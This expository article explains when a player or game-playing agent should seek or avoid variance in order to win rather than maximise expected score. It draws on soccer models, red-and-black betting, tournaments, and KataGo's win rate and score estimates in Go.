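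Now suppose two steps are left and the score is level. With the balanced play, the team has a 5% chance of moving to a position worth +0.98 and a 5% chance of moving to one worth −0.75. The expected result is 0.05 × 0.98 − 0.05 × 0.75 = +0.0115. Both sides are equally likely to score, but the team has an advantage because it can play safer if it goes ahead and take more risk if it falls behind.

Over 120 steps this advantage grows to 0.1457. The optimal policy wins about 50% of games, loses 35% and draws 15%. It uses the offensive play when well behind, the defensive play when well ahead, and the balanced play when the score is close. As time runs out, it switches plays at smaller score gaps.

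### Can the price of variance predict the switches?

The break-even rate from the normal model gives a quick estimate of when to change plays. The balanced play adds 0.1 units of variance per step, so for a team one goal ahead or behind with τ steps left, the break-even rate is 1/(2 × 0.1 × τ), or 5/τ goals per unit of variance.

A team that switches from balanced to offensive play gives up 0.25 goals per step and adds 0.5875 units of variance, or 0.43 goals per unit added. This is worthwhile when 5/τ is at least 0.43, where τ is the number of steps left, so the switch makes sense with about a dozen steps left. Switching to defensive play gives up 0.01 goals per step and removes 0.07 units of variance, or 0.14 goals per unit removed. A team one goal ahead should therefore start defending with about 35 steps left.

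The two estimates are in the right order. A leading team should switch to defence earlier than a trailing team starts its all-out attack, because switching to defence gives up less. But the estimates are rough, and solving the example backwards shows that the attack should start with six steps left and the defence with about 45.

The estimates are inaccurate because the formula assumes balanced play for the rest of the game. A team that is one goal behind with twelve steps left can continue balanced play for six more steps, may equalise without having to attack, and can attack later if it is still behind. A team that is one goal ahead expects to keep defending, so the rest of the game will have less variance than the formula assumes. When less variance remains, each unit removed now does more to protect the lead.

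A formula that treats the rest of the game as fixed can therefore adjust risk in the right direction but get the timing wrong by a factor of two. A computer can do the exact calculation very quickly for a game this small, so there is no reason to rely on the formula.

### How much is the method worth?

To test the method more widely, McMillen and Veloso generated 5,000 random problems, each with three plays. For each play, they drew the opponent's chance of scoring per step at random between 0 and 50%, then set the team's own chance at between 90% and 100% of that, so the team was weaker whichever play it chose. On a scale where +1 means winning every game and −1 means losing every game, the score-optimal policy averaged −0.0659 and the outcome-optimal policy averaged +0.1971. If there were no draws, these averages would correspond to winning about 47% and 60% of games.

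So a team that is worse at every play can still win most of its games. But these random problems favor the method because a team can increase variance while giving up very little expected goal difference. For example, the opponent might score 5% of the time in one play and 40% in another, with the team scoring 95% as often as the opponent in both. Switching from the first play to the second lowers the team's expected goal difference by about 0.026 goals per unit of added variance. The offensive play in the soccer example lowers it by 0.43, more than sixteen times as much. A team whose only risky option lowers it that much will gain less from using that option well.

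The opponent in all these problems also plays the same way regardless of the score or the time left. McMillen and Veloso acknowledge that their method treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. If two equally strong teams both used the best policy, neither could expect to win more often than the other. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from facing an opponent that ignores the clock and the score.

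In *Thresholded-Rewards Decision Problems*, McMillen (2009) considers an opponent whose behaviour is unknown at first and becomes clearer during play. He also applies the method outside games, to a system that has to get a set of words transcribed by a deadline. The system aims to maximise the chance of finishing all the words in time, so transcribing more words on average helps only if it raises that chance.

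### Saving time on the calculation

Because the cost rises with the square of the game's length, McMillen and Veloso tried three shortcuts:

- *Uniform* planning lets the agent change its play only once every k steps.
- *Lazy* planning ignores the score until k steps are left, playing for points until then, and solves the rest of the game exactly.
- *Logarithmic* planning allows changes rarely at first and more often towards the end.

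They compared these on 60 of the random problems. The size of the calculation is the number of combinations of situation, time and margin that the agent has to evaluate.

| Method | Combinations evaluated | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 43,200 | 0.1699 |
| Lazy, last 80 steps | 19,200 | 0.1612 |
| Uniform, every 2 steps | 21,420 | 0.1608 |
| Uniform, every 15 steps | 2,544 | 0.0957 |

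Lazy planning gave the best results for a given amount of work. An agent that played for points during the first third of the game and then switched to playing for the win kept about 95% of the value of the exact solution, with less than half the work. The logarithmic method came close to lazy planning with some settings and did much worse with others, but it never clearly beat it. This agrees with how little expected score is worth giving up for extra variance early in an even game.

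### Switching between ready-made policies

In larger problems, adding the score to the description of the situation can make the calculation too slow. In *Risk-Variant Policy Switching to Exceed Reward Thresholds*, Kane and Simmons (2012) avoid this by preparing several policies in advance and choosing among them during play. The agent aims to finish with a total reward above some threshold, such as a rival's best score.

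The agent prepares in two steps. First, it computes one policy that maximises expected reward and one or more that accept a lower average for a wider spread. To get a risk-seeking policy, it replaces a total reward r with δ^r, where δ is greater than 1. With δ = 1.2, each extra point multiplies the value of a result by 1.2, so very high totals count for much more than slightly low ones. Second, it simulates each policy many times from every situation and records the whole distribution of the rewards the policy goes on to collect. It needs the whole distribution because the chance of passing a high threshold depends on the upper end, which the mean and variance alone don't describe well enough.

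During play, the agent subtracts what it has already earned from the threshold to find how much it still needs. It looks up how often each policy would collect more than that from the current situation, takes one action from the policy with the best chance, and then repeats the comparison. If the policies are equally good, it follows the one that maximises expected reward. (In Kane and Simmons's tests, rewards count for less the later they arrive, and the calculation adjusts for this.)

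They tested the method in two settings. One was a version of the video game Super Mario Bros., in which the character earns points for collecting coins, killing monsters and reaching the finish. The other was a delivery problem on a ten-by-ten grid, where a driver chooses between ordinary and risky moves. An ordinary move costs 6 and advances one square 80% of the time. A risky move costs 2 but usually fails, and occasionally advances two squares. Ordinary moves cost 7.5 per square gained on average and risky ones about 8.7, so risky moves slightly raise the average cost but give the driver a chance of a trip with a very low total cost.

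| Test | Runs | Threshold | Failures, maximising expected reward | Failures, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario, simplified model | 1,000 | 30 | 228 | 187 |
| Mario, simplified model | 1,000 | 100 | 919 | 738 |
| Mario, actual game | 1,000 | 30 | 838 | 821 |
| Delivery | 10,000 | −100 | 3,120 | 2,166 |
| Delivery | 10,000 | −88.5 | 6,285 | 3,844 |

In the delivery problem, where the agent's model of the world was accurate, switching cut failures by 31% at the easier threshold and 39% at the harder one. In the actual Mario game, where the model was only an approximation, switching barely helped. It succeeded in 107 game worlds where the other policy failed and failed in 90 where the other policy succeeded, a difference that could be due to chance. With a threshold of 80, there was no improvement. An agent needs good estimates of rare results to choose the right amount of risk, and an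 approximate model is least reliable for those results.

The method also has a theoretical weakness. When the agent compares policies, it assumes that it will follow the chosen one to the end, although it may switch again on the next move. This assumption spoiled the timing of the attack in the soccer example but did little harm in the delivery problem. Kane and Simmons also solved the delivery problem with the accumulated reward added to the situation, as McMillen and Veloso do, and found no significant difference in the results.

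Adding the accumulated reward raised the number of situations from 200 to 30,000, and the solution took about 18 hours. Computing an ordinary policy for the original 200 took a few seconds, and simulating it and storing the distributions took roughly ten minutes more. An exact answer probably didn't need 18 hours, though. Every move in the delivery problem lowers the driver's total until the pizza arrives, so a single backward pass like McMillen and Veloso's should have been much quicker.

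Switching also helps when the target can move. An exact solution is valid for only one threshold, so the agent has to solve the whole problem again if a rival posts a new best score. An agent that switches only has to look up a different number in its stored distributions.

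## When is it wrong to gamble while behind?

The advice to seek variance when behind assumes that results follow a normal distribution, which is fully determined by its mean and variance. Many gambles in real games have only two or three possible results, and for these gambles the variance can be a poor guide to the chance of winning.

### More variance, fewer wins

Suppose an agent is 2 points behind with one move left and has to choose between two gambles. The first gains 3 points or loses 3, with equal probability. The second gains 19 points with probability 0.05 and loses 1 point otherwise. Both average zero, and their variances are

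first gamble: 0.5 × 3² + 0.5 × 3² = 9

second gamble: 0.05 × 19² + 0.95 × 1² = 19

The second gamble has more than twice the variance of the first but wins only 5% of games, compared with 50% for the first. The normal formula ranks them in the wrong order, giving the second a 32% chance of winning and the first 25%.

Nearly all of the second gamble's variance comes from one rare, enormous gain. The agent needs only 3 points to win, so the other 16 are wasted. Statisticians call this lopsidedness *skew*. A trailing agent does better with the opposite skew, a good chance of gaining just enough to win and a small chance of a large loss. Among gambles that average zero and have a variance of 9, the best one gains barely more than 2 points about 69% of the time and loses about 4.5 points the rest of the time.

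By Cantelli's inequality, an agent that is d points behind has at most a V/(V + d²) chance of catching up through a gamble with mean zero and variance V. This limit rises with V, so a large variance allows a high chance of catching up, but the actual chance depends on how the gamble's outcomes are distributed.

Reversing the example gives a leader who should prefer more variance. An agent that is 2 points ahead and has no safe move can either bet 3 points at even odds or take a gamble that gains 1 point with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses 19. The gamble has a higher variance than the bet (19 compared with 9), but it wins 95% of games instead of 50%.

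The usual advice to gamble when behind and play safe when ahead is reliable when the riskier option is a stretched version of the safer one, with every result moved away from the mean in the same proportion. Whatever the shape of the distribution, stretching never lowers the chance of winning for an agent whose expected final margin is negative, and never raises it for one whose expected final margin is positive. It may make no difference. For example, an agent 2 points behind wins exactly as often by betting 30 points at even odds as by betting 3, so it shouldn't give up anything to make the larger bet. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* finds that contestants should generally maximise variability in a weak position and minimise it in a strong one, but that intermediate levels are sometimes best.

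### Bold and timid gamblers

Players who are behind can also do best by taking the smallest risks available, if the odds favour them and there is no time limit. The standard example is a betting game called red-and-black. A gambler has $50 and needs $100. She makes even-money bets, staking as much of her money as she likes each time, until she reaches $100 or has nothing left.

Let p be her chance of winning each bet and q = 1 − p her chance of losing it. If she always stakes one unit, starts with x units and needs a units, she succeeds with probability

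((q/p)^x − 1)/((q/p)^a − 1)

when p and q differ, according to Random's *Timid Play*, a chapter of an online probability textbook. A gambler who always stakes $10 starts with 5 units and needs 10, so the same formula covers larger stakes. On an American roulette wheel, a bet on red wins 18 times in 38, or 47.4% of the time. The table compares a gambler who bets at those odds with one who has the casino's side of the same bets.

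| Stake on each bet | Reaches $100, winning 47.4% of bets | Reaches $100, winning 52.6% of bets |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| $2 | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| $10 | 37.1% | 62.9% |
| $50 | 47.4% | 52.6% |

The total amount she stakes explains both columns. At the worse odds, every dollar she stakes loses 5.3 cents on average. She finishes with either $100 or nothing, so her average final fortune is $100 times her chance of success, and therefore

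chance of success = (50 − 0.053 × expected total staked)/100

With $1 bets, she stakes about $940 before the game ends and loses nearly all of her $50 on average, compared with an average loss of only $2.63 on a single $50 bet. The best strategy is therefore the one that stakes the least money in total. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that this is *bold play*, in which she stakes everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

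At the better odds, every dollar staked gains 5.3 cents on average, so she should make many small bets to stake as much money in total as possible before the game ends. Random's *Optimal Strategies* proves that if the odds are favourable and the smallest bet is $1, *timid play*, which always stakes $1, is optimal. If the casino accepts bets of any size, there is no best strategy, because her chance of success approaches 100% as the stakes shrink.

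*Continuous-Time Red and Black* extends this result to a player whose position changes continuously. If the change in position per unit of time has mean μ and variance σ², the player should maximise μ/σ². A larger variance raises this ratio when μ is negative, and a smaller variance raises it when μ is positive.

A deadline changes the best strategy for a player with good odds. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2011) considers a gambler who wins 60% of her bets and wants to turn $100 into $200. Bold play succeeds 60% of the time and takes one bet. Timid play is almost certain to succeed but takes 500 bets on average. Staking roughly a tenth of her current money each time succeeds 99.99% of the time and takes only about 45 bets.

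If she has exactly T bets left, she can find the best stake by working backwards, as in the chess match. With i dollars, her chance of success is

f(i, T) = the largest value, over all stakes x, of p · f(i + x, T − 1) + (1 − p) · f(i − x, T − 1)

With one or two bets left, she should stake the whole $100. With three left, she should stake $50, which lets her succeed by winning any two of the three and raises her chance to 64.8%. With fewer than 100 bets left, $1 stakes can't reach the target. The case for small stakes therefore disappears as the deadline approaches. However, *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* proves that bold play at unfavourable odds is still optimal under a time limit, at least when the player's money changes continuously.

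Even at bad odds, the largest possible bet can be a mistake if the casino limits stakes. Schweinsberg (2018) explains why in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, and the argument can be illustrated in dollars. Suppose the limit is $30, the target is $100 and the gambler has $49. If she stakes $30 and loses, she has $19. Three wins in a row then take her to $38, $68 and $98, so she needs a fourth. If she stakes $29 and loses, she has $20, and three wins take her to $40, $70 and $100. When each bet is unlikely enough to win, a fourth win is so improbable that she should stake $29. Like the 16 wasted points in the earlier example, the extra dollar adds risk without gaining her anything she needs.

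In a game with a score, a stronger side that has fallen behind early can have favourable odds. If its expected final margin is still positive, it should avoid extra variance, as a leader does.

### Scores that rise and fall together

So far the agent has been choosing the variance of its own result, but the variance that matters is that of the score margin. If A is the agent's score and B is its opponent's, the variance of the margin is

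variance of (A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Here σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two scores. The correlation between the scores, ρ, runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when they tend to be high together and low together.

Suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the agent expects to lose by 6. If the scores are independent, the margin has a variance of 200 and the agent wins 33.6% of the time under the normal model. If their correlation is 0.8, the variance is only 40 and the agent wins 17.1% of the time. The agent's own score is equally risky in both cases, but when the scores are correlated, whatever helps the agent usually helps its opponent too, so the gap between them stays about the same.

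A leader can therefore protect its lead by copying a risky opponent, even though this makes its own score riskier. If the leader's score is certain and its opponent's has a standard deviation of 10, the margin has a variance of 100. If the leader copies the opponent closely enough that its own score also has a standard deviation of 10 and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the margin falls to 20.

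In a race between two sailboats, the leader "covers" the boat behind by staying on the same course, so both get the same wind. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) uses this tactic to explain research races between companies. In its model, two competitors repeatedly choose between two paths, each with some probability of moving a competitor forward one step. If both choose the same path, both advance or neither does. If they choose different paths, their results are independent. The leader wants to choose the same path as its rival, and the rival wants to choose a different one.

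In a small example with one round left, the better path succeeds 60% of the time and the worse one 50%. The competitor one step behind can draw level only if it advances and the leader doesn't.

| Trailing competitor's path | Leader takes the better path | Leader takes the worse path |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 0% | 30% |
| Worse | 20% | 0% |

The entries are the trailing competitor's chances of drawing level. If either competitor's choice were predictable, the other could exploit it, so both should choose at random. The leader should take the path with the better average 60% of the time and the trailing competitor should take it 40% of the time, which gives the trailing competitor a 12% chance of drawing level. If the trailing competitor always took that path, the leader would take it too, and the trailing competitor would never draw level.

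The trailing competitor gives up some expected progress to take a different path from the leader, so on average it falls further behind. Cabral proves that this happens in his longer race when one path is slightly better than the other and the lead is large enough. If one path is much better, both competitors take it, because taking the other would sacrifice too much expected progress.

### When the opponent responds

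Cabral's leader reacts to its rival, unlike the opponent in the chess match, who never adapted. In most games, both sides can change the variance and want to move it in opposite directions.

Suppose a team expects to lose by 6 points. Its own score has a standard deviation of 7 under its ordinary plan and 10 under a riskier one. The leading team's score has a standard deviation of 7 under its ordinary plan and 4 under a cautious one. The scores are independent, and no plan costs any points on average. The trailing team's chance of winning is then:

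| Trailing team's plan | Leader plays its ordinary plan | Leader plays cautiously |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.2% | 22.8% |
| Riskier | 31.2% | 28.9% |

The trailing team should take the risk and the leader should be cautious, whatever the other team does. The leader's caution cancels more than half of the trailing team's gain from the riskier plan. But the riskier plan is still better, because a trailing team that kept to its ordinary plan against a cautious leader would win only 22.8% of games.

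A two-player form of red-and-black shows how much a favourite can gain by reducing risk. *Two-Person Red-and-Black with Bet-Dependent Win Probabilities* (Pontiggia, 2005) analyses a version in which each player tries to win all of the other's money. In every round, both secretly choose a stake. If the first player stakes a and the second stakes b, the first wins the second's stake with probability w × a/(a + b) and otherwise loses her own. When w is 1, the game is fair and no strategy is better than any other. When w is below 1, the first player is at a disadvantage.

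Pontiggia proves that the disadvantaged player should stake everything each round and the favourite should stake one unit. These strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Suppose w is 0.9 and each player has 5 units. If both stake everything, the disadvantaged player wins 45% of the time. If the favourite stakes one unit at a time instead, the disadvantaged player has to win five rounds in a row, and her chance falls to 0.9⁵ × 0.5, or 29.5%. She should still stake everything, because she would win only 26.8% of the time if she also staked one unit at a time.

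The equilibrium depends on how the stakes affect the odds. Pontiggia also considers a version in which the odds of each round are fixed, whatever the players stake. The winner of a round still collects the loser's stake, so a player who stakes more risks a larger loss without increasing her possible gain or her chance of getting it. It is then an equilibrium for both players to stake one unit, even if one of them has terrible odds. Fechner (2018), in *New Inequalities for Probability Functions in the Two-Person Red-and-Black Game*, finds other rules for the odds that make the bold and timid strategies an equilibrium. One of his conditions is that the player who stakes everything must be no more likely to win two rounds against small stakes than to win one round against their sum.

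Economists have studied the same contest in races with no fixed end. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the follower a risky one. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004), both players can change the variance without changing the average. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks when the race is close, including the player who is slightly ahead, and one of them soon takes a clear lead.

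In Liu's model (*Hail Mary Pass*, 2023), taking risks can also change the average return, and players can quit. Two contestants pay a running cost to stay in a race for one prize. At every moment, each chooses between steady progress and a risky move, and only the current leader can win the prize. Liu finds that a follower who stays in the race always takes the risky move, however bad its average return.

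That result seems to contradict the break-even price of variance, which limits how much average return a trailing player should give up for a riskier move. The difference comes from Liu's assumptions. If both players make steady progress, the gap never closes, so the follower has no reason to keep paying the running cost except the chance to catch up with a risky move. The average return of that move still matters, because the follower gives up at a smaller deficit when the return is lower.

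In Liu's model, the leader plays safe if the risky move has a lower average return than the safe one, and takes the risk if its average return is much higher. In between, the leader takes the risk only when the follower is close to quitting. A good result would then drive the follower out and secure the prize, while a bad one would still leave a comfortable lead. So a leader may have a reason to gamble when the opponent can resign, which football and basketball teams can't do in the middle of a match.

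### Many rivals and one prize

In a contest with many players and one winner, a player can need to take risks even when nobody is ahead of them. Winning requires beating the best of the other scores, which is usually far above average. If each of N independent rivals has a chance F of failing to beat a given score, the chance that all of them fail is F to the power N. With a hundred rivals and an F of 99%, that chance is only about 37%.

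A player who averages 100 points but needs more than 115 should take more risk. With a standard deviation of 10 she gets there 6.7% of the time, and with 15 she gets there 15.9% of the time. The proportion of players who win a prize can reverse this advice. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* finds that contestants should prefer more risk when fewer than half of them win and less risk when more than half do. A player who only has to avoid finishing in the bottom tenth should therefore take less risk, as a leader would.

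In *Optimal Risk in Multiagent Blind Tournaments*, Perkins (2019) measured the effect in Yahtzee, a dice game where players score points for combinations such as five of a kind. In a blind tournament, everyone plays alone without seeing the other scores, and the highest score wins. Perkins entered such tournaments in a phone app and found that the winning score averaged 349 with 15 players and 563 with 10,000 to 12,000 players.

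He then calculated the best strategy in three steps. First, he assumed that every rival maximises its own expected score and found the policy that does this, which took about a week of computing time on a cluster. Second, he used that policy's scores to work out the distribution of the best rival's score for each number of rivals. Third, he used dynamic programming again to find the policy most likely to beat that score.

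| Rivals | Increase in chance of winning | Average score of the winning strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67% | 241.6 ± 43 |
| 10 | 9.44% | 234.3 ± 52 |
| 100 | 30.5% | 222.1 ± 56 |
| 1,000 | 49.9% | 209.1 ± 60 |
| 10,000 | 69.7% | 198.3 ± 61 |

The increases are relative to a player who maximises expected score. Against 10,000 rivals, the best strategy is to chase as many Yahtzees as possible, which averages 43 points less than the best strategy against one rival. The player still almost always loses, since a 69.7% increase raises the chance of winning from roughly 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 6,000.

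Perkins's rivals keep playing for a high average score. If they also took more risk, the score to beat would rise again. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) studies players who each decide how long to gamble, and finds that they gamble longer when the prizes are more unequal, and longest when the winner takes everything. If gambling loses on average, an organiser who offers one large prize gets worse performances.

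Selection can also favour agents that adjust their risk to their score when agents compete only in pairs. In *State-Dependent Risk Preferences in Evolutionary Games*, Roos and Nau simulated agents that make two choices in each generation. The safe choice pays 4, and the risky one pays 8 or nothing with equal probability. All six possible strategies average 8 over the two choices. One takes the risky choice first, then plays safe if it won and takes another risk if it lost. It finishes with 12 half the time, 8 a quarter of the time and 0 a quarter of the time.

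Roos and Nau compared two ways of producing the next generation. In the first, each strategy reproduces in proportion to its payoff. In the second, each agent meets another at random, and the next generation copies the one with the higher payoff, or picks one at random if they tie. Against an agent that always plays safe and gets 8, the strategy that changes its risk wins 62.5% of these comparisons (50% outright, plus half of the 25% that are ties).

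The simulation started with 1,000 agents of each type and ran for 100 generations. No strategy had an advantage when reproduction was proportional to payoff, but when agents copied the strategy with the higher payoff, the one that changed its risk grew to more than two-thirds of the population. The only other survivors were the two strategies that take exactly one risk regardless of the first result, which it beats only half the time. With one choice per generation instead of two, there was no first result to respond to, and neither the safe nor the risky choice had an advantage.

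The two ways of reproducing correspond to playing for points and playing to win. Roos, Carr and Nau (2010), in *Evolution of State-Dependent Risk Preferences*, connected them with a number α between 0 and 1, where a payoff difference of D counts as D^α. At α = 0 only the sign of the difference matters, and at α = 1 its full size does. The average advantage over an agent that always plays safe is then

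0.5 × 4^α − 0.25 × 8^α

Roos and colleagues find that changing risk with the score has an advantage for every value of α below 1. The advantage is 0.25 at α = 0, about 0.29 at α = 0.5 and zero at α = 1. The strategy can therefore help even when the margin matters, as long as doubling the margin less than doubles its value.

### What survives of the rule

An agent that cares only about winning should choose the option most likely to put it ahead of its strongest rival at the end of the game. Seeking variance when behind is a good shortcut when there are two sides, a fixed amount of time left, and enough small plays for the remaining changes in score to roughly follow a bell curve. The agent should use the expected final margin to judge whether it is behind, and should measure the variance of the difference between the scores. Near the end of a game, when one or two large plays will decide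 it, the agent should count the winning outcomes directly.

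## How can a game without dice, such as Go, involve variance?

In the examples so far, the uncertainty came from shots, dice, coins or bets. Go has none of these, so it isn't obvious what a trailing player could gamble on.

### Perfect players have no use for variance

If both sides play perfectly, every Go position leads to one fixed margin. In principle, an agent could find it by working backwards from finished boards, as in the chess match. Let v be the final margin from the point of view of the player about to move. Then

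v(position) = the largest value, over all moves, of −v(next position)

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and whatever the opponent gains the agent loses. (Some versions of the rules allow endless repetition, but most Go programs use rules that forbid it.)

An agent that could do this calculation would win every winnable game by maximising its score. If some way of playing guarantees a margin above zero, the largest margin the agent can guarantee is also above zero. Suppose one move guarantees a 1-point win, and another wins by 20 if the opponent makes a mistake but loses by 2 otherwise. The calculation values these moves at +1 and −2, so the agent takes the certain win. If its best move is worth −4, it will lose to a perfect opponent however much risk it takes.

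By this argument, a program that learned to predict score differences should also learn to win. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* describes a folk belief among programmers that this doesn't work, and its training experiment supports that belief. The argument fails because a full-sized board has far too many continuations for any player to calculate.

### Where the probabilities come from

A complicated Go position has a fixed result under perfect play, but a Go program can't determine it. Through training, its value network learns to express this uncertainty as a probability. Similarly, the top card of a shuffled deck is fixed, but a player who hasn't seen it should still give it a 1 in 52 chance of being the ace of spades.

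A value network can't memorise every position, so it has to give similar answers to positions that look similar to it. Suppose it can't tell 100 positions apart, and Black won 70 of the games they came from. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, training pushes the network towards the number y with the smallest average squared error:

0.7 × (1 − y)² + 0.3 × y²

This is smallest when y is 0.7. The network therefore gives Black a 70% win probability in all 100 positions, even though each is a certain win or a certain loss under perfect play. A network that learned to predict the margin would predict the average margin of the 100 games, and the variance measures how widely the actual margins spread around that average.

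Endgame puzzles let us compare such estimates with the truth. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on puzzles that another program can solve exactly. In the original 22 puzzles, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. An accurate program would rate winning moves near 100% and losing moves near 0%.

In one puzzle, only one move wins. KataGo rated that move and its main alternatives below 40%, and a long search eventually spent almost all its effort on a losing move. In another, KataGo rated both winning and losing moves highly. It found a winning move with a short search, then switched to a losing one when it searched longer. Husna and Müller also had KataGo play against the exact solver from a larger and mostly easier set of positions, and it kept the win in 90.8% of them.

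KataGo will do better in most real endgames, because the original puzzles come from a book of difficult problems and a half-point win leaves no room for error. But these positions come from the last stage of the game, when there is least left to work out, so the uncertainty in the middle of a game is presumably much greater.

### What is proved and what is assumed

*Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* connects this ignorance with the usual advice about risk. It considers a general game between two players who can both see everything, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and replaces the complexity of a game like Go with randomness in the environment. It proves that an outcome-optimal policy for this game has different preferences for uncertainty when winning and when losing. When losing, the policy chooses actions that give the score a higher variance.

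That theorem is about games with chance. It must also assume something about how scores are distributed, since a trailing agent can do worse with a high-variance gamble if the gamble is skewed. The study extends the idea to Go by hypothesizing that when players can only approximate a position's value, a deterministic game behaves like a game of chance, with the position's uncertainty serving as the variance.

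The study tested this hypothesis on an AlphaZero-like program with the help of a human expert, and found support for it. The expert was useful because a strong player can recognise an unsettled position without relying on the program's numbers. But a test with one expert and one program can't show that ignorance works like chance in every deterministic game, or how closely the two match.

### Two moves with different errors

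A small model shows what the hypothesis implies. An agent chooses between a quiet move that settles the board and a complicated move that starts a fight. Each move has one true final margin, which the agent can only estimate. Its estimate for the quiet move has an error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Its estimate for the complicated move is 3 points lower and has an error with a standard deviation of 10 points.

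If the errors are normally distributed with no bias, and the game then ends with the true margin, the normal formula gives each move's chance of winning. The rows could describe the same board with different amounts of komi.

| Estimated margin, quiet move | Estimated margin, complicated move | Quiet move wins | Complicated move wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −7 | less than 0.01% | 24.2% |
| −1 | −4 | 15.9% | 34.5% |
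| 0 | −3 | 50.0% | 38.2% |
| +4 | +1 | more than 99.99% | 54.0% |

A score-optimal agent plays the quiet move in every row, while an outcome-optimal agent plays the complicated move whenever its estimate for the quiet move is below about −0.33.

The 24.2% in the first row means that out of 1,000 positions that look like this one to the agent, the complicated move is winning in about 242. In each position the move is either winning or losing, but if the agent has to move immediately, it should treat the 24.2% exactly like a chance on a die.

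The two cases differ if the agent has time to think, because thinking can reduce its ignorance but can't change the odds of a die. If the agent in the second row could work out the complicated move's true margin before choosing, it would play that move in the 34.5% of positions where the move wins and the quiet move in the rest. Assuming the two errors are independent, it would win 44.9% of the time, compared with 34.5% if it had to choose immediately.

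An agent can also misjudge the size of its own errors. In the second row, if the true standard deviation for the complicated move is 3 points instead of 10, that move wins only 9.1% of the time. By choosing it, the agent would give up points and also lower its chance of winning. The quality of its gambles therefore depends on how accurately it estimates its own uncertainty. *Analysis Engine*, part of KataGo's manual, lists such estimates. Before any search, the network predicts how uncertain its own winrate and score are in the short term.

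### Four points behind, or twenty?

KataGo used to show users an average score, its forecast of the final margin if it played both sides from the current position. The program's author, who posts on a Go forum as lightvector, explained what was wrong with this number in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*.

In one example, the program plays 100 games against itself from one position and loses by an average of 20 points, exactly as it forecast. It wins a few games narrowly and loses most of them heavily. Another available move would lead to a stable endgame and a loss of about 4 points, with the result varying by no more than a point either way. The program avoids that move because the loss is predictable, and instead chooses a complicated move with a slim chance of winning and a much larger average loss.

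Lightvector doesn't say how often the complicated move wins. If it won 10 of the 100 games by 1 point and lost the other 90 by 22.3 points, its average score would be −20. The program would be giving up 16 points on average to raise its chance of winning from almost nothing to 10%.

The average predicts the score correctly but is misleading about the position. The player is only 4 points behind, in the sense that 4 more points would make the game even after the quiet move. The other 16 points of the average deficit are the extra loss expected from trying to win anyway.

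The difference matters to people who use the program to study their mistakes. Suppose the game was even until the player made an endgame error that lost exactly 4 points and changed nothing else. Before the error, the program would have chosen the quiet move, and its average score would have been 0. After the error, it switches to the complicated move, and the average drops to −20. A user comparing the two averages would conclude that the 4-point mistake had lost 20 points.

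Lightvector saw a similar distortion in real positions. If Black passes on the first move, White in effect becomes the first player and also keeps the komi. At a fair komi of about 7 points, Black would need 7 points to cancel the komi and another 7 to make up for moving second, so the pass should lose about 14 points. The loss in KataGo's average score was 20. Lightvector attributed the extra 6 points to the network's prediction that the player behind would give up points in later fights to improve the chance of winning.

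He was less sure how large this effect would be in general. Different training runs of KataGo produced slightly more aggressive or more cautious programs, and these differences added up over a game. Lightvector later reported that the average score in a new test version underestimated differences instead of overestimating them. An average over self-play games therefore depends on the program's style as well as on the position.

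He decided to show users a different number, the *lead*, which is how many points a player could lose and still have an even game. KataGo kept the old average for its calculations, since its reward gives some weight to points as well as to winning. The lead can still have the same problem. If the search has already settled on the complicated move, the lead will also be about −20.

In a sample analysis in KataGo's manual, one player has a lead of 8.2 points, an average self-play score of 10.5 and a winrate of 87%. We would expect the average score to exceed the lead if the trailing side gives up points to create chances, though a single position can't prove that it does.

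KataGo's manual also gives a standard deviation of 24 points for the final score in this position. With an average of 10.5 points, a normal distribution would give a win probability of only 67%. Matching the 87% winrate would require a standard deviation of about 9.4 points. According to the manual, the search makes the reported standard deviation much too high, so it is useful mainly for comparing positions. Real margins in Go also don't have to follow a normal distribution, because a single fight can decide whether a large group of stones lives or dies.

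Such a fight can make the average misleading in the opposite direction. In Gomoto's forum thread *Score mean versus probability*, a player called xela describes a position in which he wins by 50 points if he can kill a big group and loses by 2 if he can't. If the attack works 10% of the time, his average margin is

0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 2 = +3.2

The attacker's expected final margin is positive, even though he loses 90% of the time. It is positive whenever the attack succeeds more than about 4% of the time. Expected margin is a good way to judge who is ahead when many small plays make up the score, but it is misleading here because the result depends on one attack.

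Bill Spight, another player in the thread, prefers the median, the middle result when all the results are put in order. In xela's position the median is −2, which correctly puts him behind. But in lightvector's example, the median would be about −22 with the frequencies assumed above, because the program plays the complicated move in every game. A rare large win doesn't distort the median, but the median still includes the points a player gives up by gambling.

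### How uncertain a position is depends on who is playing

A complicated move can win from a truly lost position only if the opponent makes a mistake. Suppose the move loses by 20 points if the opponent finds the one correct reply and wins by 1 point otherwise. It wins 40% of games against an opponent who finds the reply 60% of the time, but only 5% against one who finds it 95% of the time. The agent's own skill also matters, because if winning requires a difficult follow-up that the agent finds only half the time, its 40% chance against the first opponent falls to 20%.

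The same position can therefore have a different variance for different players. KataGo allows for this in two ways. Users can tell it to assume that one side searches up to eight times as much as the other. According to the manual, a version of this setting that changes during play has a significant effect in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with an advantage. A separate network imitates human players of a chosen rank, from near-beginner to strong amateur, and predicts their win rate and the spread of their final scores. Users can set different ranks for Black and White.

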